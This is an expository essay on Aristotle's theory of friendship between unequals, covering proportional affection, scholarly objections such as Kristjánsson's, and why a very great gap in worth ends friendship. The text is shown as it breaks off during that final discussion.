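# Aristotle on Why Friendship Fails Across Very Great Disparities of Worth

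## What Aristotle means by friendship

Aristotle held that people of unequal standing can be friends as long as the one who merits more affection receives more. But the friendship ends when one stands very far above the other in virtue, wealth or some other good, as a god stands above human beings. In Robert Bartlett and Susan Collins's translation, *Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics* (2011), the parties then "do not even deem themselves worthy to be" friends. The meaning of this limit depends on what Aristotle counts as friendship, and his notion is much looser than the modern one in some respects and much stricter in others.

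### The treatises

Two of the ten books of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, VIII and IX, deal with friendship. His *Eudemian Ethics* covers much the same ground, with friendship in Book VII, and the two works share three books word for word. Neither title is Aristotle's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, by Richard Kraut, the names perhaps go back to the men who edited the works, his friend Eudemus and his son Nicomachus. Roger Crisp, in *Aristotle*, holds that Aristotle wrote no books on ethics and that others later made the two treatises from notes on his lectures. Most scholars take the *Nicomachean Ethics* to be the later and more developed of the two, though Anthony Kenny has argued for the reverse order.

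The authorship of a third work, the *Magna Moralia* ("Big Ethics"), is disputed. Some scholars think it is Aristotle's earliest course on ethics, recorded in his own notes or a student's. Others, including Crisp, think it more likely that someone compiled it after his time. It is therefore weaker evidence of what Aristotle himself thought.

Scholars cite all three works by Bekker numbers, named after August Immanuel Bekker, who edited the Greek text for the Prussian Academy of Sciences in the 1830s. A Bekker number gives the page, column (a or b) and line in that edition, so readers with different translations can find the same place. For example, Aristotle says that friendship ends when the gap is very great at 1158b33–1159a5, which runs from page 1158, column b, line 33 to page 1159, column a, line 5. This report calls those lines the distance passage. They are in Book VIII, chapter 7,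 abbreviated VIII.7.

### A wider word than "friendship"

*Philia*, usually translated as "friendship", covers the ties between parents and children, husbands and wives, brothers, fellow citizens, shipmates, soldiers on the same campaign, hosts and their foreign guests, and even allied cities. Some of these ties are not chosen, and some involve very little warmth. David Konstan (2008), in *Aristotle on Love and Friendship*, traces part of the difficulty to vocabulary. Latin had *amor* for love and *amicitia* for friendship, whereas Greeks used *philia* for both and relied on context to show which they meant. According to Konstan, the word sometimes means one person's love for another, whether or not it is returned, and sometimes means friendship, in which two people love each other.

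Greeks used the word broadly enough to call a father and his son *philoi*, friends, and Aristotle prefers to keep common usage where he can. He therefore could not so easily rule out friendship between people who are very unequal. Most philosophers today more or less rule it out from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on friendship, they understand friendship as essentially a relation among equals, and so doubt that parents and their young children can be friends.

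### The definition in VIII.2

Aristotle's definition of friendship has four parts, and he begins with what people love. He says they love only what is "lovable", which is good, pleasant or useful. The useful is secondary, because a thing is useful only if something good or pleasant comes of it. He also asks whether people love what is good or what is good for themselves, and answers that each person loves what appears good for him. Jennifer Whiting (2006), in *The Nicomachean Account of Philia*, points out that "lovable" (*phileton*) is evaluative here, meaning that people are apt to love what they think worthy of love. Friendship is therefore always based on something about the other person that each friend could give as a reason.

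The second part is goodwill (*eunoia*), which means wishing someone well for that person's own sake. Aristotle contrasts it with fondness for wine. A man may be very fond of wine, but the wine does not love him back, and it would be laughable for him to wish it well. At most he wants it to keep, "in order that we may have it", in F. H. Peters's older translation (*Friendship or Love*, Standard Ebooks).

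The third part is that the other person must return the goodwill, because Aristotle does not call one-sided goodwill friendship. The fourth is that each must know of the other's goodwill. People often feel goodwill toward someone they have never seen but assume to be decent or useful, and that stranger might happen to feel the same way about them. Aristotle argues that the two cannot be called friends when neither knows how the other feels. On his account, friends wish each other well because each finds the other good, pleasant or useful, and both know that the goodwill is mutual.

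Scholars disagree about how much goodwill demands. Konstan takes the wish to be emphatically altruistic. He draws on the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle's treatise on persuasion, where loving someone means wishing him good things for his sake and doing what one can to bring them about. On this reading, love is more a settled intention than a feeling. Bradford Jean-Hyuk Kim, in *Is Aristotelian Friendship Disinterested?*, thinks that commentators have relied too heavily on the phrase "for the other's sake". Aristotle's example of goodwill in IX.5 is what people suddenly feel for a competitor in a contest. They want him to do well but would do nothing to help him. Kim argues that goodwill of this sort gives nobody a reason to act.

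The two texts do differ, since practical help belongs to the *Rhetoric*'s definition of loving and is missing from IX.5's description of goodwill. Kim seems right about goodwill taken alone, but Aristotle calls it the beginning of friendship, as the pleasure of seeing someone is the beginning of erotic love. He thinks it can turn into friendship if it lasts and the people grow used to living together.

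### Utility, pleasure and character

Aristotle distinguishes three kinds of friendship, one for each ground for loving someone. Friends of utility love each other for what they can get from each other. He finds them mostly among the old, who need help more than amusement, and among younger people who pursue their own advantage. They may not spend much time together, and sometimes they do not enjoy each other's company. Friends of pleasure are typically young. They want to spend their days together, but what pleases them changes as they grow up, and they can fall in and out of love within a day.

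In friendships based on utility or pleasure, one person loves the other as a source of something. People enjoy a witty man, for example, for the pleasure he gives them and not for being the man he is. Aristotle calls such friendships incidental for this reason, and he thinks they break up easily because they end when the profit or pleasure stops. In another of his examples, a lover enjoys looking at his beloved, and the beloved enjoys the lover's attention. Both pleasures may go when the beloved's youthful looks fade, yet many such couples stay friends because living together has made them fond of each other's characters.

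Complete friendship is friendship between good people who love each other for their character. Each wishes the other well because he is a good person, not because of a service he happens to provide. Kim reads "loving someone for himself" in these chapters strictly, as loving him for his virtue, which a person can lose while remaining the same individual. Aristotle emphasizes how seldom that happens. Virtue is stable, and the friendship lasts as long as the friends are good. It also offers what the other two kinds do, since good people are useful to each other and enjoy each other's company. Slander does it little harm, because nobody readily believes gossip about a man he has tested for years.

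Aristotle calls the other two kinds friendship partly out of respect for usage. People speak of friendship between cities that have made an alliance, and between children who enjoy playing together, and he suggests that "perhaps we too ought to say" that these are friends. Friendship in the primary sense is between good people insofar as they are good. The other kinds count as friendship by resemblance, because they contain pleasure or utility, which complete friendship also contains, though they lack its stability. The friendship of pleasure comes closer to complete friendship than that of utility does, at least where both parties get the same thing and delight in each other. Aristotle associates friendship of utility with people who frequent the marketplace. Bad people can have either of the lesser kinds, but never the complete one.

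Scholars disagree about whether friends of the lesser kinds really wish each other well for the other's sake, and Aristotle gives evidence on both sides. In VIII.2 he requires goodwill in friendships on all three grounds. In IX.5 he says that goodwill does not arise in friendships of utility or pleasure, and that someone who wants another to prosper because he hopes for a share seems to have goodwill toward himself. Konstan accepts the first passage and reads "goodwill" in the second as a narrower, technical term. Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that Aristotle at first leaves room for goodwill in all three kinds but then makes no use of it, writing as though only friends of character want to benefit each other for the other's sake.

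*Aristotle's Account of Friendship in the Nicomachean Ethics* sets out a middle position in which all three kinds of friendship meet the definition, but only complete friendship meets it without qualification. A remark in VIII.3 favours this position. Aristotle writes that those who love each other wish each other good things "in that respect in which they love each other". On this view, a merchant wishes his supplier well, but only as a supplier.

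### Time and a shared life

Complete friendships are rare because good people are rare and because such friendships take a long time to form. Aristotle cites the proverb that people cannot know each other until they have eaten the required amount of salt together. Until then, neither has shown himself lovable to the other or won his trust. Aristotle says that people who quickly begin to treat each other as friends wish to be friends, but that friendship takes longer to develop than the wish for it.

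Friends must also keep spending time together. In VIII.5 Aristotle compares friendship to a virtue, which a person has even when asleep but exercises only when awake and active. Friends who live far apart keep the disposition but cannot exercise it, and a long absence seems to make them forget the friendship too. He says that nothing is so characteristic of friends as living together. People who approve of each other without sharing their lives are closer to well-wishers than to friends. Friends therefore have to be pleasant to one another, because nobody could put up for long even with the good itself if it were painful to him. The need to share a life also prevents anyone from having many complete friends at once.

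Aristotle explains in IX.9 that for human beings, living together means sharing in conversation and thought, "and not as with cattle, merely feeding in the same place", so friends can live together without sharing a house. They spend their days together on whatever they care about most, whether that is drinking, dice, exercise, hunting or philosophy. His argument for why this matters is roughly as follows. A good person's own existence is good to him, and he takes pleasure in perceiving it. A friend is another self, so the friend's existence is nearly as desirable to him as his own. He therefore needs to perceive that as well, which he does by talking and thinking with the friend.

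Kraut finds the argument unconvincing because Aristotle never explains why a good man could not get the same satisfaction from observing virtue in his fellow citizens. This objection is stronger against the claim that a happy person needs close friends than against the claim that close friends need a shared life, which is the claim relevant to unequals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friendship between people at very different levels of moral development falls short of the complete kind, even when it is based on character, because constant shared activity is less available to them.

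### Equality and worth

"Friendship is equality" (*philotes isotes*, which rhymes in Greek) was a Greek saying before Aristotle used it. He cites it at the end of VIII.5 and says it fits the friendship of good people best, because each gives back as much as he gets, in good wishes and in pleasure. The lesser friendships can also be equal, as when two witty people give each other the same amusement, or when one person supplies pleasure and the other some benefit in exchange. All the friendships he has described by the end of VIII.6 are between equals in this sense.

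In friendship, the measure of whether two people are equal is their worth (*axia*). A person's worth is what he deserves because of his virtue, usefulness, position or some other good. Bartlett and Collins translate the word sometimes as "worth" and sometimes as "merit", and Peters translates it as "desert". Worth always involves both a quality that makes a person deserving and the thing he deserves. In Aristotle's discussion of greatness of soul in IV.3, the thing deserved is above all honour. In his account of justice in V.3, it is a share of what a city distributes, such as money or offices. He notes there that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but people disagree about what merit is. Democrats say it is freedom, oligarchs say wealth, others say good birth, and aristocrats say virtue. In friendship the thing deserved is affection, and the qualities that earn it are nearly as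 varied.

By this measure, many of the people whom the Greeks called friends are far from equal. A father gives his son existence, which people consider the greatest benefit, as well as upbringing and education. A king who rules well does good to subjects who can do little for him. If friendship is equality, Aristotle must either stop calling such pairs friends or find some sense in which they can become equal. He does the second, by letting affection make up the difference in worth.

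## Affection in proportion to worth

Aristotle begins VIII.7 with what he calls friendships of superiority, in which one person stands above the other: father and son, older and younger people in general, husband and wife, and any ruler and the people he rules. As he explains in VIII.13, each of the three kinds of friendship (utility, pleasure and character) has an equal and an unequal form, so friendships of superiority are not a fourth kind. A better man and a worse one can be friends because of character, and two people can be friends for profit although one does far more for the other.

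The pairs involve more than one sort of superiority. Kristjánsson (2018), in *Ten un-Aristotelian reasons for the instability of Aristotelian character friendships*, notes that some interpreters think Aristotle means only inequality of moral character. He thinks the examples point to status and power, and that Aristotle expected people of higher status to be better people too. Few readers today accept that assumption, least of all about husbands and wives. Aristotle thought men naturally more fit to rule than women, though he allows in VIII.12 that spouses can be friends because of virtue if both are decent, since each has their own virtue. His account of how unequals become friends requires only that people sometimes deserve different things from each other, as a parent and a young child do.

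### Why neither should seek the same return

Aristotle holds that unequal friendships differ from one another. A parent's friendship with a child is unlike a ruler's with his subjects, because parents and rulers do different things for the people below them. He adds that the two sides of a single friendship differ as well. A father's friendship for his son differs from the son's for him, and a husband's for his wife differs from hers for him.

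Aristotle's two reasons are that each of these people has a different virtue and function (*ergon*, the work that belongs to someone in that position), and that each loves for a different reason. In VIII.12, a father loves his son as something of his own, almost as a part of himself, while the son loves his father as someone good who stands above him and has given him the greatest benefits. Aristotle concludes that because the grounds of love differ, so do the love and the friendship.

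Neither party therefore gets the same thing from the other, and neither should look for it, though equal friends can trade like for like. A father should not expect his small son to feed and teach him, nor should a son expect his father's obedience. The friendship lasts when children give their parents what they owe them for bringing them into the world, and parents give their children what they owe them in turn. The public-domain translation that Cleveland State University hosts as *Book 8* calls such a friendship "abiding and excellent", while Harris Rackham's version of the *Nicomachean Ethics* calls it "enduring and equitable". The Greek adjective, *epieikes*, can mean decent or fair, and Rackham's choice raises the question of how to judge fairness between unequal friends. People who exchange the same thing can compare amounts, but a father's gift of an education and the respect he receives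 for it cannot be compared in that way, so Aristotle needs another standard.

### The rule as a ratio

His standard is proportion. In every friendship of superiority, he says, the affection too should be proportional, so that the better person receives more of it than he gives. The same goes for the more useful person and for anyone who is superior in some other way. When affection follows merit, "a kind of equality" results, and people take equality to be characteristic of friendship. The rule can be written as an equation:

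**affection the superior receives ÷ affection the inferior receives = superior's worth ÷ inferior's worth**

There are only two people involved, so the affection the superior receives is the affection the inferior gives, and the other way round.

Aristotle had already used this form of proportion in his account of justice in V.3, where a city divides honours or money among its citizens. As Fortier (1971) explains in *Aristotle on Social Friendships*, the calculation has four terms, two persons and two things, and a fair division keeps the same ratio between the things as between the persons. If one man is worth twice as much as another, or has contributed twice as much, he should get twice as much. Mathematicians of Aristotle's time called this geometrical proportion and contrasted it with arithmetical proportion, which depends only on the difference between what each party has, regardless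 of who the parties are.

The *Eudemian Ethics* nearly states the rule for friends as an equation. In VII.10 the superior friend claims that the ratio of what he gets from the inferior to what the inferior gets from him should equal the ratio of himself to the inferior. Aristotle is reporting what superiors demand, and the passage concerns benefits more than affection, but it shows that he thought of unequal friendship in terms of ratios.

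Aristotle gives no numbers in either work, so any numerical example is a reconstruction. Suppose an older man's worth is 2, his younger friend's is 1, and affection can be measured in units. If the older man gives 5 units, the younger should give 10. The older man then receives 10 units for a worth of 2, and the younger receives 5 for a worth of 1, so each receives 5 units per unit of worth. If the younger man gave only 5, the two would feel equally strongly about each other, but the older man would have a complaint by Aristotle's rule, because he would receive 2.5 units per unit of worth, half his friend's rate.

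In this example the two men are still unequal in worth, and they receive unequal affection. Only the ratios are equal, which explains why Aristotle qualifies his claim of equality. He defines proportion in V.3 as equality of ratios.

The same numbers can also describe what each man gives. Each man's worth multiplied by the affection he gives comes to the same product (2 times 5 for the older man, 1 times 10 for the younger), so the younger man makes up for his lesser worth with more affection. This reading treats affection as something people contribute, while the other treats it as something they deserve, like an office or a prize. Aristotle speaks of affection according to merit in VIII.7, which favours the idea that it is deserved. His remark in VIII.8 that unequals can become equal by loving suits the idea that it is contributed. The two equations are rearrangements of each other, so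 the arithmetic cannot show which reading is right.

The rule sets only the ratio between the two affections, not their amounts. In the case above, affections of 5 and 10 satisfy it, and so do 50 and 100. Aristotle is therefore not telling superiors to be cool toward the people below them. A father may love his son very much, provided that the son loves him even more, though this condition becomes harder to meet as the gap in worth grows.

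The rule also assumes that people can compare worth, which is often doubtful, given the disagreement about merit that Aristotle reports in V.3. The basis of a friendship partly resolves this, since business partners compare usefulness and friends of character compare virtue. Even so, nobody can say that one person is exactly twice as good as another. Aristotle could not have meant people to apply the equation exactly, and in practice his rule means that they should love the better or more useful friend noticeably more.

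Rackham's note on the word "proportionate" in the *Nicomachean Ethics* explains it as "unequal, and proportionate to the benefits received". On that view, the superior deserves extra affection in return for the benefits he has given. This explanation suits fathers, rulers and useful friends, but it suits the better man, whom Aristotle names first, less well. Someone of excellent character deserves more love because there is more in him to love, even if he has done his friend no particular favour. Benefits come under only one of Aristotle's three grounds for love, the useful. Rackham's note is therefore accurate for friendships of utility but too narrow for friendships of character.

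### Loving and being loved

Under the rule, the superior friend has the position most people would choose. Aristotle says at the start of VIII.8 that most people would rather be loved than love, because they are eager for honour and being loved feels much like being honoured. He thinks this is why they enjoy flattery. He describes the flatterer as a friend in an inferior position, or someone who pretends to be one and to love more than he is loved.

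This description of the flatterer makes sense only if inferiors normally give extra affection. In Rackham's note to this chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the inferior is the friend who gets more than he gives and restores the balance by returning more affection or esteem than he receives. A flatterer imitates this extra affection. The man he flatters sees someone loving him more than he loves in return, and infers that he is worthy of it. Aristotle's phrasing leaves room for sincere flatterers, who are inferior and feel the affection they show. A superior may find it hard to tell sincere flatterers from pretenders, since both behave the same way.

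Aristotle then distinguishes being loved from being honoured. Most people, he says, enjoy being honoured by powerful men because they take it as a sign of benefits they hope to receive. Others want good and knowledgeable people to honour them because this confirms their own opinion of themselves. In both cases people want honour for the sake of something else. But they enjoy being loved for its own sake, so he infers that being loved is better than being honoured and that friendship is desirable in itself.

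Yet Aristotle thinks friendship consists more in loving than in being loved. His evidence is the pleasure mothers take in loving their children. Some mothers give their children to others to bring up, and go on loving them without asking for love in return if they cannot have it. They seem content to see the children doing well, even though the children do not know who their mothers are and so give them nothing of what a mother deserves. Aristotle adds that we praise people for loving their friends. He concludes that loving is the characteristic excellence of a friend, and that the friends who last are those who love according to worth.

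Aristotle then applies this to unequals. In one translation of *Book 8*, "It is by loving more than in any other way" that they can be friends, since loving can make them equal. In Rackham's, they become friends by giving affection in proportion to desert. The Greek is simply "in this way", which refers back to loving according to worth in the previous sentence, so Rackham's fuller version gives the sense better. Loving alone does not make friends equal, because an inferior who loved his friend only a little would still fall short.

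Equality between unequal friends depends on the inferiors' affection, which they can offer without wealth, power or long experience. This answers a problem that VIII.7 leaves open, because inferiors could do nothing to bring about equality if it depended on matching what the superior has or does. A poor man cannot match his rich friend's gifts, and a son can never give his father existence.

The rule also limits what inferiors can ask for. Aristotle says that lovers sometimes look ridiculous when they demand as much love as they give. The demand may be fair if they are equally lovable, but it is absurd if there is nothing lovable about them. The love someone can claim in return depends on his own worth, not on how strongly he loves.

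### Honour for one, gain for the other

Friends give each other more than affection, and unequal friends quarrel about the rest. Aristotle says in VIII.13 that complaints arise mostly in friendships of utility, where each party wants more and thinks he is getting less than he should. In VIII.14 he describes the quarrel between superior and inferior, and presents a reasonable case for each.

The better man thinks he ought to get more because a good man deserves more. The more useful man thinks he ought to get more too. He says that a useless friend should not get as much as he does, since otherwise the relationship becomes a public service instead of a friendship. The Greek word is *leitourgia*, the duty by which Athens made its richest citizens pay for warships or choruses. Both men compare friendship to a business partnership, in which those who put more in take more out. The man in need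 argues instead that a good friend helps people who lack something, and he asks what use there is in being the friend of a good or powerful man if one gets nothing out of it.

Aristotle thinks both friends are right to claim more than the other, but of different things. The superior should get more honour and the inferior more gain, since, in the translation of *Book 8*, "honour is the prize of virtue and of beneficence", whereas gain is the help that someone in need requires. He finds the same arrangement in cities. A city honours people who benefit the public, but it does not let the same person take both money and honour from the common stock. Nobody puts up with the smaller share of everything, so the city gives honour to a man who has spent his wealth on it and pays the man who prefers to be paid.

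Help, money and instruction go mainly from the superior to the inferior, while honour goes mainly the other way, along with the larger share of affection. According to the *Eudemian Ethics*, the inferior inverts the superior's ratio, so that the greater man gives more and receives less. This alone would make the friendship a burden on him, so honour makes up the difference.

A teacher and a student of philosophy illustrate this arrangement. The student gains knowledge he could not have found alone, and cannot teach his teacher anything of comparable value. In return, he can offer attention, praise and lasting gratitude. If he also wanted the teacher to honour him as much as he honours the teacher, he would be claiming the larger share of knowledge and an equal share of honour. The teacher would then have the larger share of neither, whereas Aristotle holds that each friend should get the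 larger share of something.

Aristotle accepts that honour cannot always match what a person has received. He says that friendship requires what a person can do, not what the other deserves. His examples are the honours people give to gods and parents. No one could return the equivalent of what he has received from them, but people consider a man decent if he serves them as well as he can.

Aristotle concludes that a son may not disown his father, but a father may disown his son. The son is in debt to his father, and nothing he does can repay what he has received. The father, as the creditor, can cancel the debt and let his son go. Aristotle doubts that a father would do so unless the son were extremely wicked, because of the natural friendship between them and because it is human not to refuse a son's help.

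In the moderate case, with worths of 2 and 1, the younger man can give twice the affection he gets, and the two can reach equality. A son may be unable to make a full return to his father. Aristotle then requires him to do his best, and counts the two as friends although the debt remains. The equation therefore gives the ratio the son should aim at, but his father can fairly demand only as much as the son is able to give.

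### Do inferiors really love more?

Kristjánsson calls the rule "astounding" and attacks it in three ways. He has in mind friendships of character between people of unequal standing, such as mentors and the people they guide, or PhD supervisors and their students. He calls the two parties the guru and the disciple. He says he relies a good deal on armchair psychology and personal experience, because social scientists have done very little research directly relevant to Aristotle's friendships of character.

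His main objection is that the rule contradicts ordinary psychology, including Aristotle's own account of it. In IX.7 Aristotle says that benefactors seem to love the people they have helped more than those people love them. A superior friend is usually a benefactor, as a father is to his son or a good king to his subjects. Superiors would then usually love more than they are loved, which is the reverse of what VIII.7 requires.

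Aristotle treats this fact as a puzzle in IX.7, and begins with most people's explanation, that beneficiaries are like debtors and benefactors like creditors. Debtors would be glad if their creditors did not exist, while creditors take care that their debtors stay alive and well. Aristotle says that Epicharmus, a Sicilian comic playwright, would perhaps accuse them of looking at the matter from its bad side. He concedes that it does seem human, since most people have short memories and are keener to receive benefits than to give them. But he thinks the comparison fails. A creditor has no love for his debtor and wants him safe only in order to be repaid, whereas benefactors love those they have helped even when they are of no use and never will be.

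Aristotle offers four explanations of his own. The first compares benefactors to craftsmen. Every craftsman loves his product more than it would love him if it came to life, and this is especially true of poets, who dote on their poems as parents do on children. The person a benefactor has helped is in a sense his work. Everyone loves his own existence, and we exist by being active, by living and doing things. The work shows in actuality what its maker was potentially, so he loves it because he loves existing.

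Second, the benefactor acted nobly and takes pleasure in the person he helped. The beneficiary sees nothing noble in having received help, but at most something useful, which is less pleasant and less lovable. The usefulness also passes, while the noble act remains good to remember. Third, loving resembles activity and being loved resembles passivity, so love goes with the more active party. Last, people love more what they have worked for. Those who made their money are fonder of it than those who inherited it, and doing someone good takes effort while receiving it takes none. Aristotle thinks this also explains why mothers love their children more than fathers do, because mothers suffer more in bringing them into the world and know better that the children are theirs.

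The third of these explanations is the most awkward for Aristotle. In VIII.8 he argued that friendship lies more in loving than in being loved, and used this to show how an inferior can raise himself to equality. But in IX.7 he uses the activity of loving to explain why the superior loves more. In VIII.8 he also illustrates the essence of friendship with mothers who love their children and get nothing back, which fits poorly with his claim one chapter earlier that parents should receive more love than they give.

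An obvious defence is that Aristotle says in VIII.7 how much affection there *should* be, while in IX.7 he reports how much there seems to be. Kristjánsson anticipates this defence and rejects it, arguing that Aristotle consistently bases his norms on the psychology of real people.

The defence is better than he allows. In IX.7, Aristotle presents the fact that benefactors love more as contrary to reason and in need of explanation. It would be surprising only if one expected beneficiaries to love more, and VIII.7 gives the reason for expecting that. A norm based on human psychology also does not have to describe how most people behave. Aristotle remarks in VIII.13 that nearly everyone wishes to act nobly but chooses what brings a benefit, and he does not adjust his account of the noble to suit them. Forgetful beneficiaries likewise fail to do what they should.

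This covers only part of IX.7, however. Forgetfulness belongs to the explanation that Aristotle sets aside. In his own four explanations, benefactors love more for reasons that involve no fault. A good father will love his son as his own work, but a good son, however grateful, cannot love his father that way. Kristjánsson's objection therefore still holds, in a stronger form than he gives it. If the rule concerns affection as a whole, even excellent parents and children will normally break it.

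Aristotle can avoid this result if the rule concerns only one sort of affection. In VIII.7 he says that the parties love for different reasons and that their love differs accordingly. One person can love another for his goodness or usefulness, and also out of closeness, as parents love their children and poets their poems. The benefactor's extra love in IX.7 is of the second sort. It depends on his having made or helped the other person, and would be as strong if that person had little worth. The rule in VIII.7 would then apply only to the first sort. A son may esteem his father more than his father esteems him, as the rule requires, even though the father is the more attached of the two. This makes the two chapters consistent, but Aristotle calls both sorts by the same name and never says that the rule covers only one. On this reading, the rule also leaves out a large part of what parents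 feel for their children.

Kristjánsson's second objection is that someone superior in virtue will also be better at recognizing it, so the guru notices the first signs of virtue in the disciple, while the disciple cannot appreciate the depth of the guru's character. The *Rhetoric* says that the young think they know everything. A disciple who does see how much he stands to gain may value the guru mainly as a source of benefits. Kristjánsson mentions a student who approaches a famous professor knowing how useful a lasting connection would be, and who has to keep that thought from becoming the reason for the friendship.

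A good judge of character sees both the student's virtues and how undeveloped they are, so better perception does not by itself produce more love. If his affection follows what he sees, he will love the student for the virtue the student has, and perhaps for his promise, but not more than the student's worth warrants. The difficulty lies with the student, who may love too little because he does not understand whom he is dealing with. Aristotle's answer would be time, since he holds that nobody can know another's character until they have spent years together. In an unequal friendship, the inferior's affection ought therefore to grow as he improves and becomes better able to see what the other is like, and the friendship is likely to be least balanced at the beginning.

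The third objection is that older people are more likely to have a crush on younger ones than the reverse. Kristjánsson offers this as a hypothesis about intellectual as well as erotic attraction. Even if it is correct, it does not clearly count against the rule, because worth depends on what the relationship is based on. In a love affair based on looks, the younger and better-looking person is the superior, and under the rule he should receive more love than he gives. Aristotle accordingly describes the plain lover as ridiculous for expecting to be loved equally in return. A supervisor infatuated with a student's freshness of mind is in a similar position. He is superior in learning, but he is attracted to something the student has and he lacks. The objection does show that two people can each be superior to the other in different respects, and Aristotle gives no method for weighing those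 respects against each other.

Kristjánsson concludes that the rule is neither psychologically nor morally plausible. If it is a necessary condition of unequal friendships of character, he argues, they must be extremely difficult to form and even harder to keep. Aristotle does not make exact proportion a condition of being friends, since he lets a son remain his father's friend while owing him more than he can ever repay, but he does connect proportion with whether a friendship lasts. In VIII.8 he says that lasting friends are those who love according to worth, and he opens VIII.14 by saying that friendships of superiority break up when each party expects to get more than the other. The better man is among those who complain there, so Aristotle knew that unequal friendships could fail in this way even when one of the friends was good.

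## Why a great distance ends friendship

An unequal friendship can end because one friend feels he has received too little. In the second half of VIII.7, Aristotle says that two people also stop being friends when they are very far apart in worth, even if neither has given too little. The lesser of them, he adds, does not even ask to be friends.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle explains that affection in proportion to worth produces a kind of equality between unequal friends. He then adds that equality does not seem to work the same way in friendship as in justice, and his evidence is that friendship ends when the gap between two people is very great (1158b29–1159a3). He does not say in this passage why a great gap has this effect, so readers have to find the reason in the rest of his account.

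### Two equalities in opposite orders

The Greek adjective *ison* means both "equal" and "fair", so a Greek could call a man's share *ison* even if it was far smaller than his neighbour's, provided he deserved no more. In his translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Harris Rackham adds "fair" in brackets after "equal" at this point, and F. H. Peters does much the same in *Of friendship between unequal persons and its rule of proportion*.

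Aristotle distinguishes equality by quantity, in which each person has or gives the same amount, from equality by worth, in which each has or gives in proportion to merit. He says that in justice equality by worth is primary and equality by quantity is secondary, while in friendship the order is reversed.

An example from *Politics* III.9 shows why worth comes first in justice. Aristotle reports the argument that a man who put one mina (a hundred drachmas) into a fund of a hundred minas should not share equally with the man who put in the rest. If the fund earns another hundred minas, a fair division gives the first man 1 and the second 99, so that each gets one mina for every mina he contributed. Equal amounts would be fair only if the two had contributed equally.

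Equality by quantity applies in the law courts, which Aristotle discusses in V.4. A judge who makes a swindler pay back what he took treats him and his victim as equals, regardless of which is the better man, and restores to each what he had. But a city that hands out money or offices must first settle what people deserve, because what counts as an equal share depends on it.

Aristotle's standard case is friendship between people of equal virtue, who have no imbalance to settle because each gives about as much as he gets. Just before comparing friendship with justice, he claims only that proportional affection makes unequal friends equal *pōs*, "in a way". They are equal in proportion, as shares of 1 and 99 minas can be, and in friendship this is the lesser sort of equality.

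Readers have understood "primary" in two ways. Rackham and Peters take Aristotle to be ranking two senses of the word "equal", so that friends are equal in the full sense only when the amounts are the same. Aristotle's adverb, *prōtōs*, favours their reading, because he used it in VIII.4 when he called the friendship of good people friendship in the primary sense. Thomas Aquinas, in *Friendship*, his thirteenth-century commentary on Book VIII, takes "primary" to mean first in a sequence of steps. In matters of justice, people first judge each person's excellence and then make the exchange equal. In friendship, the two people must first be equal before each gives the other what his excellence calls for.

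If Aristotle is ranking senses of "equal", then equality by quantity is the best form of equality between friends, but a friendship might exist without it. If he is describing steps, people need equality by quantity before they can become friends at all.

### Equals and friends in the *Eudemian Ethics*

Aristotle also puts equality by quantity first in the *Eudemian Ethics*. Arum (2023), in *Aristotle on Political Friendship and Equality*, argues that a friend in the strict sense, in that treatise, is both good and equal by quantity to his friend, which Arum calls "arithmetic" equality. Part of the argument rests on how Aristotle handles words with several connected meanings. People call a scalpel, a diagnosis and a discussion "medical" only because each is connected with the art of medicine. Aristotle says that the different friendships are likewise friendships because of their connection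 with one primary kind.

Aristotle divides friendships of virtue, utility and pleasure into equal and unequal forms. He calls both forms friendships but says that only equals are friends. A father and son would thus have a friendship without being friends in the strict sense.

Aristotle allows friendship across more inequality in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that people are "no longer" friends when the gap between them is very great, which implies that people with a smaller gap are friends, and in VIII.8 he says outright that unequals can be friends. He therefore draws the line between moderate and extreme inequality here, rather than between equals and unequals as in the other work.

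Arum reports that Michael Pakaluk and Malcolm Schofield doubt Aristotle wrote the *Eudemian Ethics*, because they find its account of friendship between citizens so much more egalitarian than the rest of his work. Schofield also considers that Aristotle may have written it for a different audience. Arum replies that Aristotle shows the same preference for equality by quantity throughout the *Nicomachean Ethics* and the *Politics*.

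Arum argues that friendship rests on equality by quantity, citing the lines in VIII.8 where Aristotle says that equality and likeness make for friendship. But in those lines Aristotle is also explaining how affection can make up for inequality. He supports Arum's claim much more plainly in VIII.7, where he says that equality by quantity comes first in friendship. Aristotle puts the equalities in the same order in both treatises, though his account of who counts as a friend differs between them.

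### The gap as evidence

Aristotle says this order "becomes clear" if a great interval arises between two people in virtue, vice, resources or anything else. Such people, he says, are no longer friends. His word for the interval, *diastēma*, also means the distance between two points or two musical notes.

Vice is a surprising item in Aristotle's list. Virtue and wealth give a person worth, so the rule of proportional affection can apply to them. Vice gives nobody a claim to affection, and a great difference in vice is hard to express as a ratio of merits, yet Aristotle counts it as a distance. The word for resources, *euporia*, covers money and means in general, and "anything else" could include power, wisdom or birth. Since he joins the items with "or", a great gap in one of them is apparently enough to end a friendship.

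Arum points to *Politics* IV.11, where Aristotle says that a city with very rich and very poor citizens, and few in between, becomes a city of masters and slaves. The rich despise the poor, who envy them, and he thinks nothing could be further from friendship, since enemies do not want to share even a road. A character in Euripides' *The Phoenician Women* similarly praises equality for binding friends together and warns that without it the lesser hates the greater. Aristotle quotes the warning in the *Eudemian Ethics*.

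In VIII.7, Aristotle says that people so far apart do not even claim to be friends, and he mentions neither envy nor hatred. The verb, *axioun*, comes from the same root as *axia*, "worth", and means to think someone worthy of something, or to claim it as one's due. Some translators use "expect" instead, which loses the connection to worth. Aristotle does not say at first which party makes no claim, but in his example of kings he specifies the people far below them. He uses the same root again at the end of the passage, where he says that people "worthy of nothing" do not claim the friendship of the best or the wisest.

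The inferiors in VIII.7 have no grievance, because they judge their own worth, conclude that they have no claim to friendship, and do not ask for it. But the needy man in VIII.14 protests when he gets little from a powerful friend, because he thinks friendship entitles him to help. Worth determines how much affection each friend should receive when the gap between them is moderate, but if the gap is very great, the lesser person concludes from it that friendship is out of the question.

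Aristotle's claim that a great distance ends friendship is puzzling after what he has just said about proportion. If one friend's worth is 2 and the other's is 1, they are equal by worth when the first receives 10 units of affection and the second receives 5. If their worths are 1,000 and 1, affections of 1,000 and 1 make them equal just as exactly, because a ratio can be any size. If friendship needs equality, and proportional affection provides it, a huge gap should do no more harm than a small one.

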